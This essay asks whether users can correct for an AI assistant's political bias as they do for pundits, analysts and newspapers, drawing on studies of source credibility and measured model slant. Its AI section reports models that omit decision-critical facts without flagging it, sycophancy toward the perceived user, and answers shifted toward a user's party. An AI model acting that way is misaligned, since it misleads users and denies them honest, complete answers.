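# Can users discount an AI's biases the way they discount a pundit's?

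## What correcting for a source's bias involves

People often adjust for the known leanings of their sources. A newspaper reader who knows that a columnist supports the governing party will expect it to win fewer seats than the columnist predicts. The same reader may give less weight to a bank analyst's praise for a company after learning that the bank sells the company's shares. People make these adjustments imperfectly, without training and often without noticing. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now do part of the columnist's and the analyst's work, and their answers can be biased too. Whether users can adjust for an assistant's biases in the same way depends partly on what the adjustment requires, which is much more than general suspicion.

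### Error and distance from the middle

Bias is a systematic tendency to err or select in one direction, unlike random error, or noise. If a bathroom scale always shows two kilos too many, subtracting two kilos corrects the bias. No fixed subtraction can correct a scale whose error varies randomly from one morning to the next.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a similar definition in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), where bias is a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this too broad, citing a basketball referee who always calls a foul on the attacker when a defender steps sideways into the attacker's path. The foul should go against the defender, but because the referee makes the same mistake for both teams, the reviewer would call him incompetent rather than biased. This seems right as a point about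 the English word. But the broad definition is more useful to someone trying to learn from the referee's calls, because a spectator who knows his habit can reverse those calls, which wouldn't work if he were guessing.

A source's lean is the political direction of its bias, and anyone who states a lean has to say what they are measuring it from. They could measure from the truth or from the midpoint between the parties, and the two can easily differ. Suppose one party says a bill will cost $2 billion, the other says $10 billion, and it ends up costing $2 billion. A columnist who predicted $2 billion was right, despite being at one end of the political range, while a columnist who predicted $6 billion was exactly in the middle and wrong by $4 billion. A reader who adjusted the accurate prediction toward the middle would end up worse informed.

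*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) defines bias only by comparison. One outlet can be to the right of another, but there is generally no way to establish which outlet is unbiased or where the centre lies, and a centrist way of choosing facts has "no special normative status". The exception is outright misstatement, which can be compared with a truthful report. So a reader can hope to correct a forecast toward the truth, since an election or a final bill will eventually reveal it. But no later event settles a question such as how high taxes ought to be, so there a reader can only measure a source's distance from a stated reference point.

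### What a layperson can go on

To adjust for a source, a reader needs evidence about the source. Checking its claims one by one is seldom an option, since a reader who could do that would hardly need the source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked through this predicament for a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions of his own on the subject that he would rely on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence open to such a person:

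1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records, meaning past statements scored against what turned out to be true

Experts' arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because he cannot check most of the premises. He can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman allows this as an indirect sign of greater expertise. Goldman is still wary of it, since a well-coached witness also gives quick, smooth replies.

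Counting how many experts agree can overstate the evidence, because some may only be repeating others. Suppose an expert would assert a certain claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Hearing the assertion then doubles the odds that the claim is true. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view separately doubles them again. A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says would do so whether the claim was true or false, so his agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman proves more generally that a second opinion counts as extra evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. Credentials have the same problem, since a diploma is a form of agreement by the people who issued it.

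A source's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader can tell from this gap which way to correct for company sponsorship, but not exactly how much. Companies may also choose to sponsor work on their more promising drugs, in which case some of the gap would reflect accurate reporting.

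Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In his example, an ordinary person in the year 2000 cannot say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A novice who repeatedly sees someone get such predictions right has good reason to credit that person with expertise, without becoming an expert himself. But novices can't always get this evidence. A juror, for example, has no way to collect an expert witness's past record.

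Unlike Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts, the columnist's reader has to decide how much to change their mind after hearing one source, and numbers help with that.

### The arithmetic of discounting

Statisticians who pool medical studies face a precise version of the problem a columnist's reader has. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a setup in which each study's result is the sum of the true effect, some bias and random error. The analyst subtracts a best guess of the bias, then gives the study less weight the more uncertain that guess is.

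The same two steps work for a reader who starts with an opinion. Let the truth be the number of seats that the columnist's party will win. Before opening the newspaper, the reader expects m seats, with variance s². The columnist's report is

r = truth + bias + noise

where the bias has mean b and variance v, and the noise averages out at zero. The variance v stands for the reader's own uncertainty about how biased the columnist is. If truth, bias and noise are independent and follow normal distributions, the reader's best estimate is

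m + k(r − b − m), with k = s² / (s² + v + noise variance).

The reader subtracts the expected bias from the report, then moves from the prior expectation toward the result by a fraction k of the distance between them. This fraction shrinks as the bias becomes harder to predict. The remaining variance is s²(1 − k).

Suppose the reader expects 50 seats with a variance of 100, or give or take about 10 seats. The columnist forecasts 70, the noise variance is 25, and columnists like this one run 10 seats too high on average. A reader who knows the bias is exactly 10 has k = 100/125 = 0.8 and estimates 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58 seats. A reader who ignores the bias estimates 66. A reader who expects a bias of 10 but is quite unsure of its size, with v = 100, has k = 100/225, or about 0.44, and estimates 54.4. This reader's estimate is also less certain, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 seats, compared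 with 4.5 for the reader who knows the bias.

The table adds two more readers, and shows what each would make of a second possible forecast, 50 seats.

| How the reader treats the bias | k | Estimate after a forecast of 70 | Estimate after a forecast of 50 | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.80 | 66 | 50 | 4.5 |
| Knows it is 10 | 0.80 | 58 | 42 | 4.5 |
| Expects 10, unsure of the size | 0.44 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 7.5 |
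| Expects no particular direction, unsure of the size | 0.44 | 58.9 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Disregards the columnist | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Discounting is believing a source less, or differently, because of what one knows about its bias. It has two parts in the formula. Correction is subtracting b, and down-weighting is using the smaller k that comes from a larger v. The two are hard to tell apart after the forecast of 70, when the reader who only corrects ends up at 58 and the reader who only down-weights ends up at 58.9. The difference is clear after the forecast of 50. A partisan who predicts only 50 seats for his own side is delivering bad news, so the reader who only corrects drops from 50 to 42. The reader who only down-weights stays at 50 because the forecast matches her existing estimate. An experiment that shows people changing their beliefs less after they learn of a source's bias therefore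 doesn't establish whether they corrected or down-weighted.

Blanket distrust means believing a source less on everything, whether it is right or wrong. In the formula, the reader lowers k for every report, in the extreme case to zero, regardless of b and v for the subject. The last row of the table shows the result. She avoids the columnist's optimism but also loses whatever he knew. Suppose the columnist also writes about cricket, where his bias is zero, and the other numbers stay the same. A report of 70 should then move her estimate to 66, but it stays at 50 because she ignores him on every subject.

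Reading more of the same source does not help much with an uncertain bias. If the columnist published many forecasts from the same standpoint, and they averaged 70, the noise would cancel out but the bias would remain. With v at 100, the reader could never get beyond k = 0.5, or 55 seats. Past forecasts help more when the reader can compare them with results. Four of these would reduce v from 100 to about 6, provided that the columnist's bias is the same each time. This is the quantitative case for Goldman's preference for track records, and it depends heavily on that assumption.

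Where no such record exists, even professionals have to use judgement to estimate b and v. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, reanalysed eight comparative studies of a preventive treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one was a randomised trial. Assessors went through each study with a checklist of possible flaws and marked a plausible range for the bias each flaw might cause. Adjusting for these biases moved the combined estimate by about 10% and almost tripled its variance, so the main effect was to make the analysts less certain. The ranges were the assessors' opinions, and Villner and Bottai point out that if experts hold mistaken assumptions, the adjusted summary will perpetuate them.

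An ordinary reader's guess at b is also weak because it depends on what the reader already believes. If the party really is heading for 70 seats and the reader expects 50, an accurate columnist will look 20 seats too optimistic. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that even a perfectly rational reader who is unsure of a source's quality will rate it higher when its reports match her prior expectations. The same problem arises when people accuse each other of bias. Kelly holds that a good reason to think an opponent biased is a good reason to discount the opponent's arguments. His critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the opponent often has just as much reason to return the charge, and suggests that both sides should perhaps become less confident.

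### When every statement is true

The bias discussed so far has been a shift in a number, but much political bias takes other forms. Gentzkow and colleagues compare how three outlets opened their reports on a battle American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. Fox News wrote that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fending off ambushes. *The New York Times* mentioned as many as 54 dead insurgents, and added that Iraqis disputed the toll and spoke of growing anger. Al Jazeera's English website reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians, including a child. The reports give sharply different impressions, but these details don't show that any outlet said something false.

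Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish filtering, in which a source selects what to report, from distortion, in which it misstates what it knows or needlessly withholds it. If a source distorts by adding a constant, a reader who knows the constant can subtract it and lose nothing. Subtraction can't correct filtering, because everything the source reports may be accurate. Suppose an advocate of a policing scheme accurately describes three districts where crime fell after the scheme began. The text would be the same whether the scheme ran in three districts or thirty. To correct for the selection, the reader must work out what is missing, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as of the advocate.

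(Selection is not always a disservice. A reader who wants to hear the best case for the scheme is better off with the advocate than with a neutral summary, and Gentzkow and colleagues note that which selection is most useful depends on the decision the reader faces.)

Under some conditions a reader can fill the gaps exactly. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who holds a fixed number of pieces of data about a product and wants the customer to buy as much as possible. He may reveal or conceal each piece, but he cannot misreport any. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands how the salesman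 behaves is right on average, so the estimate can never be too high either. Withholding data gains the salesman nothing, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out. In the policing example, a reader who knows that the scheme ran in ten districts, and that its advocate would have mentioned every success, can infer that the seven districts the advocate left out were disappointments.

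The result holds only under demanding conditions. The salesman must be unable to lie, perhaps because of advertising law or because the customer can test the product. Communication must cost nothing. The buyer must know which conclusion serves the salesman's interest and be able to detect that he is holding something back. If she doesn't know how much data he has, his silence might just mean that he had nothing to report. Milgrom also relaxed one condition by supposing that the buyer can take in only a few of the facts. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable facts, up to that limit. A sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact shown, which keeps her from being fooled on average, though she never learns how much worse they are.

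A user of an AI assistant is badly placed on most of these counts. The assistant can state falsehoods, its answers are short compared with what it could have said, and the user usually doesn't know how many relevant facts there were. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) put 100 everyday questions, on matters such as health, money and safety, to five models, with and without a saved note that the user prefers short, simple answers. In every model, the note raised the share of answers that lacked a decision-critical fact, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the answers that lacked such a fact gave no sign of the omission. These omissions came from brevity, so they are not evidence that the models favor a side, but they do show how little a careful reader has to go on when each remaining sentence is true.

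An assistant's answers depend on the text the model first learned from, later training in which people's ratings reward some answers over others, the system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user writes anything), and personalisation (changes based on what the assistant knows about the user, such as a saved note). Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a strong correlation between the political stances in open-source models' training data and the models' behaviour, in most cases before any later training. Personalisation can then make answers differ between users, so two users may not be able to share an estimate of an assistant's bias the way two readers of one columnist can. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, had six models answer questions about the 2026 US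 midterm elections from identical search results, and a stored note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points.

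## How well people discount pundits, analysts and newspapers

Few newspaper readers know a columnist's average error, let alone its variance, so the fair comparison for an AI's users is how well people discount human sources in practice. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how the name on a message changes its effect. More recently, economists have looked for discounting in votes and share trades. Some groups of people seem to correct for a source's bias almost fully, while others act on biased advice as if the adviser had nothing to gain.

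### Distrust and how it fades

In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave each student in a Yale history class a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from essentially the same facts. At the end of each article, the researchers named as its source either one that most students trusted or one that most did not. Some booklets credited the submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others credited it to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

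Because the texts were identical, differences in their effect could be attributed to the name of the source. Among the 61 students who attended all three sessions, the trusted sources produced a net shift of opinion toward the article's conclusion in 23.0% of cases, and the distrusted sources, such as *Pravda*, in 6.6%. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84% and 82% of quiz answers correct.

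The size of the gap depended heavily on the topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer persuaded 36% of readers and *Pravda* persuaded none on balance. On the future of cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine, though with only about 30 readers on each side this may have been chance. Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that, because they had no group that read the articles without a name, they couldn't separate discounting of *Pravda* from extra trust in Oppenheimer.

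Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. That left net shifts of about 12% and 14%, so the discount had disappeared. Psychologists call the delayed gain for a distrusted source the sleeper effect. The students hadn't come to trust *Pravda*, and more than half of those who had started out disagreeing with a distrusted source could still name it when asked. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people stop connecting a claim with its source, so a question about submarines brings the argument to mind without reminding them of the newspaper.

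Other researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) ran 16 experiments on it and called it notoriously difficult to obtain in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*. According to the textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*, it appears reliably only when people notice the important arguments, learn the reason for doubt after the message, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the source is. A columnist's name usually appears above the column, so the effect is probably a smaller problem for newspaper readers than the Yale result suggests. It is more of a concern when people learn about a bias after reading.

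Warning people before they receive a persuasive message seems to make them slightly harder to persuade. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier review of 12 studies in which people who were warned changed their minds less than people who weren't. The average correlation was 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in attitudes.

### Advice that goes against the grain

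Researchers can tell whether readers correct for a source's bias or distrust everything it says by looking at how they respond when it argues against its own side. Only readers who correct for the bias should find that argument more persuasive than usual.

The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested in 1978 how people discount a speaker's likely bias, using a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. They varied what students knew about the speaker's background and audience. A background in business might have given him one-sided information, which they called knowledge bias. An audience with strong views might tempt him to misrepresent his own, which they called reporting bias. The speech was more persuasive when it contradicted what the background or audience had led students to expect. A Lumen Learning psychology textbook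 cites this work for the point that people may discount an expert witness paid by the lawyers.

Newspaper endorsements offer a similar test outside the laboratory. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) used daily surveys of new people during the American presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2004 to compare a newspaper's readers before and after it endorsed a candidate. Their 2009 version, which covers 32,014 people, estimates each newspaper's lean from its ownership and its readers' voting intentions before the endorsement. On this measure, *The New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, Al Gore, in 2000, and the *Dallas Morning News* had a 17% chance.

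A reader who knows that a newspaper endorses Democrats nine times in ten learns very little from another Democratic endorsement. In Chiang and Knight's model, a rare Republican endorsement from that newspaper should move her nine times as far as each Democratic one. Nine small shifts toward Democrats then cancel one large shift toward Republicans, so the newspaper's lean gives neither party a lasting advantage.

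Chiang and Knight estimated that the predictable endorsements by *The New York Times* and the *Dallas Morning News* each persuaded less than 1% of readers to switch, while surprising ones from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* persuaded about 3%. They then tested whether endorsements had an additional effect that didn't depend on the paper's lean, as they would if readers took them at face value. The estimated effect was negative and statistically insignificant, which they took as support for the view that readers filter out bias completely over the view that they don't filter it at all.

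The result got stronger when Chiang and Knight looked only at self-described moderates, which counts against the objection that a strongly liberal paper has few readers left to persuade because most are already committed liberals. A more serious weakness is that the finding is only just significant (at the 90% level) when each newspaper's readers can follow their own trend over the campaign, and not significant in another demanding version of the analysis. The data are also too noisy to rule out that readers filter out most of the bias but miss some.

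Newspaper endorsements are also easy to discount. They are openly opinions, they can go only one of two ways, and readers have had years to learn each paper's politics.

### Professional and amateur investors

Stock analysts' ratings are almost as simple as endorsements and have a well-known upward bias. An analyst's employer earns more commission from "buy" ratings, because anyone can buy a share but mostly only its owners can sell. Companies may also stop talking to analysts who rate them poorly. The incentive is stronger for an affiliated analyst, whose bank also helps the company sell its shares or bonds. Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined 121,130 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 in a 2004 working paper and found that fewer than 5% advised selling.

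*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compares how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' stock recommendations. The working paper version treats trades above $50,000 as large and mostly made by institutions, and trades below $20,000 as small and mostly made by individuals.

| Analyst's rating | Large traders | Small traders |
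|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No reaction |

Large traders treated each rating as though it were one step lower, selling when an analyst said "hold". They must have been correcting for the bias, because merely giving the rating less weight would have weakened their response without turning it into selling. They also discounted positive ratings further when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders took the ratings literally and made no allowance for affiliation. Over one year, a portfolio that exactly followed affiliated analysts' recommendations did 17.8% worse than expected given the market's performance, compared with 4.5% worse for one that followed unaffiliated analysts.

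Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes effort. But Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because anyone who follows ratings could notice that almost none say "sell" and allow for that without knowing anything about a particular bank. However, trade size is only a rough guide to who is trading, and trading data don't capture small investors who read a "buy" rating, distrusted it and did nothing. The study therefore shows naivety among small investors who act on ratings, but not necessarily among all who read them.

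Professional training alone doesn't guarantee good discounting. Most high-quality scientific journals require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Maderer (2019), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes a study in which these disclosures had no effect on peer reviewers' recommendations, even when authors reported a conflict. The reviewers also gave similar marks for methods, conclusions and objectivity. Unlike reviewers, fund managers lose money when they trust the wrong person, which may be why they learn to discount.

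### Slant without a verdict

Most political slant reaches people through ordinary coverage, which has no single verdict for them to discount. Economists were able to measure the effect of such slant because Fox News spread unevenly. The channel launched in October 1996, and neighbouring towns often got it in different years because their cable companies struck deals at different times. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by November 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. Vote shares in the two groups had not been diverging before the channel existed.

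That comes to about 200,000 votes nationwide. Only some residents watched the channel, so the effect on each viewer was larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel convinced 3% to 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending mainly on how they counted the audience. A later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a baseline estimate of 4% to 8% of the audience.

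A new channel could persuade even viewers who discount carefully. If they aren't sure how far it leans, they should attribute its praise of George W. Bush partly to bias and partly to Bush's merits. But the effect should shrink as the lean becomes obvious, and DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decrease between 2000 and 2004. They therefore take seriously the alternative that viewers allowed too little for the bias and kept doing so.

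The persistence is decent but inconclusive evidence for that view. Part of the effect seems to have come from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic areas, rather than from changed minds. Coverage can also change a careful viewer's mind by reporting true things that other channels leave out. Still, together with the endorsement study, the result suggests that people are better at discounting an opinion they expect than a slant in the selection of news.

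### When the source admits its interest

The usual remedy for a hidden interest is to make the source disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discount too little even after a disclosure, and that disclosure can make the advice worse.

Their experiment used jars of coins. In a dissertation of the same title, Cain describes how 147 students played either advisers, who could examine each jar closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The estimators read an adviser's suggestion before guessing the jar's value, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and only some of their estimators were told so. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

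| What advisers were paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess | Average size of error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess widened by less than $2.50, a change that was not statistically significant. So estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors than those who didn't, and probably earned less, though the drop in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

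Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more to compensate for the discounting they expected from estimators, and also because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but this was a coincidence. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice often brought their guesses closer to the true value. The errors were larger partly because the guesses were more scattered. Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using real houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

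Replications have found the same exaggeration by advisers. The evidence about listeners is weaker, and it isn't clear that disclosure reliably makes them discount more. Another of Cain's experiments, with Don Moore, suggests why. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, and others read that the person wanted them to answer too low. The suggestions pulled answers strongly toward them, and the warnings made no significant difference, even though they told students which way to correct.

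Embarrassment can also stop people from discounting advice. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found across four experiments that disclosing a conflict of interest lowers trust in advice but can also make people worry that rejecting it would look like an accusation. A patient may doubt a doctor's recommendation and still follow it to avoid offending the doctor. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, a field experiment, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) concluded that letters about doctors' ties to industry informed patients but could not be relied on to make them account for possible bias.

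Disclosure does not always do harm. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Laboratory results on whether disclosure helps conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient has much less evidence of bias when a doctor sincerely believes in a sponsor's drug.

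### How people judge a source's record and bias

Goldman's novice could do better by looking at track records, but pundits seldom have records that anyone can check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had to create them for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked for probabilities of specific outcomes so he could score the answers. On average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

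Readers could not have used these scores to choose a pundit, because Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity. Ordinary punditry is also much harder to score than his questions were. A columnist who writes that a government "could well fall" gives no date or probability, and can claim to have been right whether or not it falls.

Without a track record to judge by, people may rely on how confident someone sounds. This is reasonable if confident people are usually right. Audiences can also revise their opinion of a confident person who turns out to be wrong, but they have to see the mistakes first. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this with mock jurors, who at first found a confident witness more credible. Once they learned of an error in the testimony, they preferred a witness who had been less sure on that point.

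People's own politics also distort their estimates of bias. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought the same reports favoured Israel. Because of this hostile media effect, readers can correct a fair report for a bias they only imagine and end up further from the truth.

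The Yale experiment found a milder version of the same problem. When an article came from a trusted source, such as Oppenheimer, 72% of the students who already agreed with its conclusion thought the facts justified it, compared with 50% of the other students. For distrusted sources, such as *Pravda*, the figures were 51% and 37%. A student's prior opinion therefore mattered about as much as whether the source was trusted.

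### A fair standard for AI users

Users would match the better human examples of discounting bias if they treated an AI assistant roughly as newspaper readers treat endorsements. An answer that fits the assistant's known lean would move them less than one that goes against it, and they would believe it as before on subjects where it has no lean. They wouldn't have to correct by exactly the right amount, or remember a month later where they had picked up an argument. It also isn't reasonable to hold them to the standard of institutional investors, who read ratings for a living and lose money if they misread them, because someone asking a chatbot about a tax proposal is more like a small investor.

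The right comparison also depends on the kind of answer. If a user asks which candidate to vote for and the assistant names one, the right comparison is the endorsement study, in which people discounted bias fairly well. If the user asks for an explanation of the tax proposal, a slanted answer is more like slanted news coverage, which people have been much worse at discounting. If a biased explanation from an AI shifts some readers' views, that alone doesn't show that they are worse at discounting an AI than a television channel. To show that, a researcher would have to present the same slanted text as coming from each source and give people equally good information about how each one leans.

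## The view that users can learn which way an AI leans

Newspaper readers can discount an endorsement because they know the paper's politics. Optimists think people can learn an AI model's politics too. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, argues that Americans need reliable measurements of how models lean so they can choose models that reflect their values. With the same measurements, users could also correct for a model's lean, and a model is in some ways much easier to measure than a columnist.

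Testers can ask a model the same question in thousands of separate chats, changing the party's name in half of them, and no chat has to contain any trace of the others. When a columnist attacks a bill, his readers never see what he would have written if the other party had proposed it. If someone asked him, he would remember the column and take care to sound consistent. MIT researchers studied 16 million chatbot answers about an election, as Fortune (2025) reported, which is far more than any pundit would agree to give.

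Users can also ask a model to argue against its own answer, which helps when the answer has left out evidence. A columnist's reader would have to find another columnist to get the opposing case. In the policing example, the user could ask for the strongest case against the scheme and any districts where it failed. The reply may be incomplete or wrong, but it gives her something to look up.

### A test that a user can run

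A user can check whether an assistant treats politicians of both parties alike by using paired prompts, which are two questions that differ only in a party or a name. For example, she could ask for a yes or no answer on whether a made-up Democratic senator should resign for missing 40 of the last 100 votes while campaigning for a friend, then ask again with "Democratic" changed to "Republican". Because the senator doesn't exist, a difference in the answers can't be explained by a difference between two real politicians' records.

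A user testing an AI's lean should start a new chat each time and turn off the assistant's memory of earlier chats. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* took both precautions where possible when it gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, and it asked every question three times. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, varied its answers on 42.5% of the questions.

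This variation makes a single pair of chats nearly useless. Suppose the assistant says "yes" 70% of the time for the Republican and 40% of the time for the Democrat. One pair of chats would show harsher treatment of the Republican only 42% of the time, no difference 46% of the time, and harsher treatment of the Democrat 12% of the time.

With 20 chats for each version, a typical result would be 14 "yes" answers against 8, a gap of 30 percentage points. Even if party made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. With 100 chats each, the same gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points, small enough to be confident about the direction. Few people will run 200 chats, but one volunteer could do it and publish the result for everyone else.

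A clear gap between the two verdicts would show that the party label changes the assistant's judgment in this case, without anyone having to agree on where the political centre lies. It wouldn't show which verdict is right, or which way the assistant leans on taxes. Finding no gap wouldn't prove the assistant unbiased, since it could judge both senators alike and still leave out every good argument against gun control. To test for that, the user could ask for the best case for and against a gun bill and compare the two.

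The assistant's answers may also depend on who it infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) links the left-leaning results of standard questionnaires to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Paired prompts only partly avoid this problem, because someone who asks whether a Republican senator should resign may come across as a Democrat. The user could add "I'm a Republican" to both versions and see whether the gap changes.

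A test with memory off may also differ slightly from what a user sees every day. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked identical questions with memory on and off. Memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

### What 10,007 Americans saw

In a much larger test in 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The topics included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Then 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of the answers.

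The judges compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction. The results therefore measure perceived slant, the lean readers say they see in a text.

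On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in seven. Readers perceived the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second-strongest perceived slant. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

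Results for individual models are more useful to a user. Readers saw a left slant in the answers of OpenAI's o3 on 27 of 30 topics and no slant on the other three. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and no slant on 21. A user who treated every Gemini answer as left-leaning would have corrected wrongly on 24 of the 30 topics.

The study tested models from early 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 in late March of that year, as Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* notes, and both companies have since replaced the models tested, so the scores aren't a reliable basis for adjusting for a current assistant. When the researchers looked at the major models available by late summer 2025, readers rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only one they didn't rate as noticeably left-leaning. The order of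 the companies had changed within months, but readers still generally rated the models as left-leaning.

The order also depends on the method. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) scored models on 46 policy questions from a survey of American voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side, but the Grok models were on average the most conservative. Picking a survey answer is a different task from explaining an issue, which may account for the conflicting results for Grok. A user can therefore put more trust in the finding that these models leaned left than in any ranking of them.

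Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the resulting answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to use a model that gave such answers. Republicans perceived the largest drop in slant. On the death penalty, the original answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition because execution allows no second chance, and it omitted victims' families and deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and described the states as still divided.

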